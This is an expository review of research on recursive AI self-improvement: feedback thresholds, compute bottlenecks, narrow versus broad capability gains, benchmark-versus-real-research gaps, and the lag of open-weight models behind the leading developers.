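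He considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the generation time, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time could fall no further, and then level off as AI approached some limit. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and that pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but A would stay finite at every date, though an observer might conclude that capability was heading for infinity.

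Ruling out infinitely fast progress provides little reassurance. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

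R = χ · a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system. σ is how much harder further progress becomes with each unit of capability. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1.

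Suppose one unit of capability could make research 20% more productive, but people have to check the work, so the realised gain is only half that, or 10%. If the same unit makes the next step 8% harder, R is 10/8, or 1.25. If only a third of the 20% gain were realised, R would be about 0.83, and the feedback would fade. A laboratory could therefore raise R above 1 by testing and adopting AI's ideas more efficiently, without a better model.

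Burtsev's number, R, agrees with Jones's equation. If capability is the logarithm of A, the recursive gain is λ and the growing difficulty is β. With no losses, R equals λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

The formula does not include the overall speed of research. A company that doubles its spending may progress much faster without changing R, and a company that has just crossed the threshold may look much the same as before. Burtsev therefore warns against inferring R from the slope of a benchmark chart. The delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to also limits how fast gains can multiply. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how much research the company does in the meantime.

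R can also fall again. Within a given approach to AI, the remaining improvements get harder to find until the difficulty outweighs the gain. A scientific breakthrough could then create new room for improvement and start another period of growth.

Burtsev simulated several cases. In the baseline, which has no feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With weak feedback, R stays below 1, but AGI still arrives almost three years sooner and the gap to superintelligence shrinks to 53 years. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show different patterns of growth, so these dates are not forecasts.

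Several developers together can also sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined R is 1.1. The spread of capabilities, the forecast's fourth claim, could therefore help cause the acceleration described in its third claim.

### The strength of the feedback today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. In their basic account, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement through two paths:

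- Directly, because existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Call this elasticity d.
- Through AI, because better algorithms make AI more capable by an elasticity c, and more capable AI speeds up research by an elasticity s.

Acceleration sustains itself if the two paths together exceed one:

d + c · s > 1

If d is 0.5, c is 2 and s is 0.3, the total, d + cs, is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If s is 0.2 instead, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. In Jones's equation with AI as the only researcher, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI contributes λ, so the total is r = 1 − β + λ.

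To estimate where AI development stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition and measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Both the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have roughly tripled each year. They infer that 1% more research effort produces about 1% more efficiency.
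2. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index.
3. To keep the loop going, that 0.065 points must produce at least another 1% of research effort. A full point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

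The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

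Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4%.

But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have been worth about 19%, well above the threshold. These figures are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

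The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold increase. If that estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold rises. The calculation therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining.

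*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among its co-authors. The paper cites an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this conclusion, so it does not add independent support.

The feedback could also weaken after a promising start. Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel had a similar limit because it handles only part of Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly and to cause "growth spurts" that stall when the parts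 it hasn't improved become the bottleneck.

They also cite an experiment at METR on the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Running more copies of the same agent would have helped much less than Jones's equation suggests.

### What full automation might change

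Eth and Davidson consider a later stage, when AI can do all the research that leading AI companies do. They explain the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is efficient enough for two copies to run on the same hardware, which doubles the rate of research. If the next two doublings take six papers and then 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take three papers and then 4.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the number of copies reaches infinity after eight months.

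Eth and Davidson measure how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. The number corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation, so it is not comparable with r, although both have a threshold of 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Eth and Davidson's measure is 2 but r is 1.3.

They drew on estimates by Epoch AI for five areas of computing:

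| Area | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI, but its figure ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, measures how much data they need rather than how much computing power.

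Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements made after training and new abilities that do not come from efficiency. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers also had more computing power each year when they made the historical gains. They put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed after full automation and nobody slows the process down.

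Their measure affects how long fast progress lasts more than how fast it is at first. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. If the measure is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If the measure is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

More recent estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated, these values held and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

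These estimates are compatible with the one by Cunningham and colleagues. Doubling research effort may be enough to double software quality, while today's AI still adds too little effort to keep the loop going by itself.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) connects the two stages. In Jones's equation, researchers are interchangeable, so enough first-year students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. Progress then depends on capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

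How much AI speeds up research depends on both the share of tasks it can do and how efficiently it does them. If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's figures imply that even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 366 times. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, it only spreads the same computing power across more tasks.

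Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough. AI does not have to do every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly. Growth could therefore accelerate while AI still had gaps in its research skills, and well before it matched people at everything else.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, but their 95% intervals, 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52, include values below 1. In simulations that varied all the inputs, acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but did so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

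The capability estimate may be too high. Tadepalli bases it on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI completes half the time. Ord points out that this measure could become infinite while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, because the tests cover a fairly narrow range of tasks.

### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

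AI can supply more ideas and code, but researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and that final training runs used the rest. If research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed fixed, most of the new researchers might have to wait to test anything.

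How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort F with a formula that combines computing power K and labour L:

F = (γ · K^((s−1)/s) + (1 − γ) · L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

Here γ sets the importance of computing power, and s now stands for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, and labour then grows 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. If s is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If s is 0.5, it stays below twice its original level, no matter how much more labour is added.

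When s is above 1, an intelligence explosion has the usual condition that λ exceeds β. When s is below 1, computing power caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated s from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an s of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

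They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Each experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper, because a test at nearly full scale needs more computing power as the leading models grow. With this change, s was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

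The data cannot show which version is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their estimates would not change if the true ratio was higher but constant, but if it rose or fell over time, both could be wrong, the second badly so.

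Eth and Davidson offer several reasons to think AI could work around a shortage. One is that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version shows a weakness in this argument. Better algorithms also make the leading models more advanced, and if useful experiments must keep up with those models, the chips cannot run more of them. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem, noting that tests on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about one many generations later.

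Researchers with a limited number of chips may be able to learn from small experiments instead of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But a fixed reduction in the computing power each experiment needs increases the number of possible experiments only once. For AI to keep speeding up AI development without more chips, it would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

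Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment more informative. AI systems could look for bugs before a run, choose more promising ideas, stop failing tests early and analyse every result in detail. But the agents in Epoch AI's test kept repeating almost identical training runs, so more AI labour will not necessarily bring the better judgement that would save computing power.

Finally, researchers could focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and control software. These have helped a great deal so far, but Ord expects such quick loops to reach a limit unless the underlying model improves.

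Computing power for training could be a bottleneck even if experiments are not. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, AI capability might follow the formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

If T, the computing power used for training, stays at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. Past estimates of algorithmic progress would then overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

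But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected more computing power each year. If they expected a fixed amount, they would have reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do. Historical data cannot show how much they would find, because the leading companies have never had to do this kind of search.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would directly test how well one substitutes for the other, but it would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour could reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

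## Rapid gains in some skills without gains in others

The growth equations represent AI capability as a single quantity, but the feedback loop depends only on skill at AI R&D. AI could therefore quickly get better at improving AI while improving slowly at most other work. The forecast that narrow systems will drive AI progress requires that this uneven progress can last for more than a short time.

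### When only research skills feed back

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into a narrow capability, which helps researchers improve algorithms, and a broad capability, which determines how much AI adds to the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capability speeds up further research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is still d + c · s > 1, but c and s now describe only the narrow capability. The condition does not depend on broad capability, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI remained poor at negotiating a contract or running a hospital.

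For broad capability to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep adding enough to it. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises broad capability by b percent. If b falls as algorithms improve, the acceleration in algorithms has to outweigh the fall:

d + c · s + q > 1

Here q is the percentage change in b for each 1% improvement in algorithms. If d + c · s is 1.1 and q is −0.2, their sum is 0.9. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, they are improving about 26% faster than at the start, but broad capability is improving about 21% more slowly.

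A shortage of data could make b fall. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling alone might make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. But other practical skills may depend on data that nobody has collected.

Cunningham and colleagues think q is close to zero for AI capability as a whole, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each multiplication of computing power. But most benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a slowdown in other kinds of work might not affect the index.

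Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. The skills that accelerate would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which are valuable outside AI research. Narrow progress could also become broad if an AI system trying to raise a benchmark score happened to discover a way for models to learn from few examples while in use. They still consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

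### Growth spurts and natural ceilings

Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula for the "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI has not improved become the bottleneck. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the computing costs of the steps add up. The overall efficiency, A, is then:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both steps have an efficiency of 2, A is 1. If AI can improve only the second step, the gains soon shrink:

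| A₂ (A₁ stays at 2) | Overall efficiency, A | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| Infinite | 2 | – |

Someone who saw only the first doubling could easily expect too much. Progress can speed up again if people or AI improve the first step. Once the second step takes almost no resources, doubling A₁ doubles A.

Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may improve much further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster. Evaluating a new model architecture takes far more.

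METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The agents had up to $10,000 per run but soon ran out of cheap improvements. METR estimated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people were cheaper. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models may do better.

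Progress can also speed up for a time when developers change how they use their computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

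### Benchmarks and everyday research

AI has made some of its fastest gains in mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on research-level problems, and Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Progress in programming has also been fast. METR's time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that skills relevant to AI research were also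 getting harder to measure.

The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This makes the early gains on METR's chart less impressive and the recent gains more impressive.

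AI looks much less capable on real research tasks inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time. Adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, the estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

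Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times. Naam attributes the discrepancy largely to real work being messier than benchmarks, whose designers have to choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

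The 80% standard also hides a good deal of progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly by type of work, according to OpenAI and to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures:

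| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Verifiability does not fully explain this pattern. Engineers can test model-serving code for speed and errors, yet agents did worst at writing it. Such code has to fit into a large existing system, which may matter more than whether it can be tested. The agents may also have received harder assignments in some areas than in others, and OpenAI warns that staff could change what they delegate as models improve.

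Tests of other professional work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Does training on checkable tasks improve other skills?

The gap would matter less if training on verifiable tasks made models better at everything else. Developers train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the methods that produced correct answers more likely. For tasks without a correct answer, developers can instead use a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer.

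*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a small, four-billion-parameter language model. Each version of the model trained on 5,000 prompts, and the versions differed only in their prompts and type of reward. An AI judge evaluated open-ended conversation by comparing the model's responses with those of another model.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (win rate) |
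|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More verifiable data did not close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts, covering many subjects, still won only 30.3% of the comparisons. By contrast, training on chat prompts improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on maths problems did.

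*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) supports the second result. After reinforcement learning in an open-ended environment, a model kept or slightly improved its scores in code editing, mathematics and other areas.

Training on problems with verifiable answers does not always improve other skills, even other kinds of reasoning. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that mathematics improves with training in any of four subjects, while logic and puzzle skills improve mainly with training in those same areas. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

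Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training makes a model favour the strategies that work on the training problems. In the simplest version of their theory, it abandons the rest, so the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task becomes:

new chance = old chance of a favoured strategy that works / old chance of any favoured strategy

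The same training can help with one unfamiliar task and hurt with another. Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30%, and analogy 20%, and training favours the first two. Its chance of choosing the right method rises from 30% to 37.5% on a task that only trial and error can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on a task that requires analogy.

A model can also stop using a favoured strategy outside the training conditions. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model learned to find several inputs for which a text-processing function would give a certain output. It worked step by step on problems like those in its training, but on different ones it stopped reasoning and tried possibilities at random or in sequence, with little success. Adding related problems to the training helped.

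All these experiments used small models or narrow sets of problems, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. They suggest that developers can train some broader skills directly instead of waiting for them to emerge from mathematics. But a conversation is much easier to judge than a research programme, because people can say at once which of two replies they prefer, while it may take months to find out whether a decision about what to study was right.

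### The case that breadth will follow

If good research requires general skills, AI can keep speeding up research only by acquiring them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", similarly argued in 2007 that a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself, would still need general intelligence and would have its full effects only after acquiring it.

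Some recent evidence fits this view. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but that some specialists in initial training told the company they had developed ideas with its coding agent. One said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another still trusted their own judgement over the agent's but was not at all sure this advantage would last.

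General models have also moved into areas far from mathematics and code. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically for robot control. This is good evidence that the gains extend across subjects, but success at a robot task such as unscrewing a bottle cap is still easy to check.

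### The case that friction will grow

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to its own development. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post, he predicts that progress will still be closer to linear than exponential, because each round of improvement loses some of its potential gain.

Lambert's main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a better score is not always more useful. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other skills. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert sees as a different ability from optimising a single measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't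 yet do open-ended AI research* also predicts that progress on verifiable tasks will speed up narrow work without leading to broad recursive improvement.

He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to supervise them. If agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, N agents speed it up by:

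speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast, 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast. Lambert thinks many researchers can direct three or four agents but few can find useful work for 30 or 40. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and just over 10% were running at least 16. Competition for money and computing power also slows progress, though Lambert considers the effect small.

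Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a mathematical version of the argument about supervision. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. People must specify those decisions, and also check the work, correct errors and divide the task into parts. Their total effort is:

H = (ν + checking + correction + division) × E

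The terms in brackets together give the average human effort per decision. If 10% of decisions are novel and the other work adds 5%, a project with 1,000 decisions requires 150 units of human effort, and one with 2,000 requires 300. A better agent lowers both figures, but doubling the number of decisions still doubles the effort. In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a more capable agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36.

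Automatic tests reduce the work of checking and correction, but a test that can identify a good result does not specify what the agent should aim for. Without such a test, people have to check agents' work closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

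Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportional relationship rather than proving it. The assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. If the chance that a decision is novel fell to 1/2 by the second decision, 1/3 by the third and so on, specifying 1,000 decisions would take about 7.5 units of effort, and specifying 2,000 would take about 8.2. An AI model that learns efficiently while in use would therefore remove much of Liang's bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think the discovery of such a model could also turn narrow progress into broad progress.

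Even without that discovery, proportional effort does not rule out acceleration. If better models kept halving the human effort per decision, the same staff could direct twice as much research with each halving. The friction argument depends on these reductions slowing down, which Liang's model does not predict.

### Observations that would favour each view

Measuring the same kinds of work repeatedly would help distinguish the two views. If agents' success at building training environments and writing serving code caught up with their success at monitoring runs, broad gains would look more likely. If they mastered the easier work while the rest stayed below 30%, the friction argument would be stronger. The tasks would have to stay equally difficult over time, and there is no guarantee of that in OpenAI's current data.

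Companies could also record how many hours people spend on projects of different sizes. Liang predicts that a project twice as large will need about twice as much human effort. If it needed only slightly more, agents would be handling novel decisions or learning from earlier ones.

METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used an automatically scored task. Repeating it with an open-ended task, such as planning a research project, would show whether newer models help as much with that kind of work. Experts would judge the results without knowing which model each person had used.

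Another test is whether using many more agents greatly speeds up progress. iXBT reports that agents' working time per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only modestly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates from late 2024. This favours friction as an explanation, although models in training may not yet reflect the recent surge in agent use.

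METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up and, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot check whether the acceleration extends to research judgement or comes mainly from faster work on verifiable tasks.

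## How fast new capabilities spread

Faster progress at one AI company changes little elsewhere until other people can use the results. Three delays slow the spread of a new capability. The developer has it in an internal model before releasing a public model with it. Rivals then need time to match it, including those that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Finally, people and organisations have to make it part of their everyday work. In 2026, the first two delays usually lasted months, while some researchers expect the third to last decades.

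### From an internal model to a public one

Companies rarely disclose when an internal model first reached a given level, so outsiders can usually measure the delay before release only if a company announces a model before releasing it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it to developers on April 16, 2025, almost four months later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards. Both intervals are minimums, because the companies had working models before they announced them.

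This first delay also makes rivals look closer to the leader than they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an open-weight model is four months behind the best public model, and the best private model is three months ahead of the public one, the full lag is seven months.

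### From the leading developer to open-weight models

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The time since that date is the lag, which averaged four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Because scores on its capabilities index are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. If the open model's central estimate must be higher, the lag is six months.

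The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI and OpenAI estimate that leading models gain 14 to 16 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is six or seven months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better.

In Raschka's results, the lag depends heavily on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag drops when a strong open model appears and then grows by a day every day, so figures from launch day make it look shorter than it usually is. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its launch on December 1.

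The lag also varies by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On short tasks, the better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

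Open models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found open models 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-model developers tune their systems more aggressively to public tests.

| Measure | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
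| General capability (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models,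 and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leader is. If the leader's capability doubles at a steady rate, its advantage over a follower is:

advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Suppose the follower is always six months behind:

| Leader's doubling time | Advantage with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 2 times |
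|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 months |

If a follower made exactly the same progress as the leader six months later, the lag between them would stay at six months, but the gap in their capabilities would grow as the leader sped up. Recursive improvement could therefore increase the leader's advantage without changing the lag that Epoch AI and others measure.

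Including the leading company's delay in releasing its models makes the difference larger. If its private models are four months ahead of its public ones, the full lag is ten months. The company's advantage is then about 3-fold with a six-month doubling time, but 32-fold with a two-month one.

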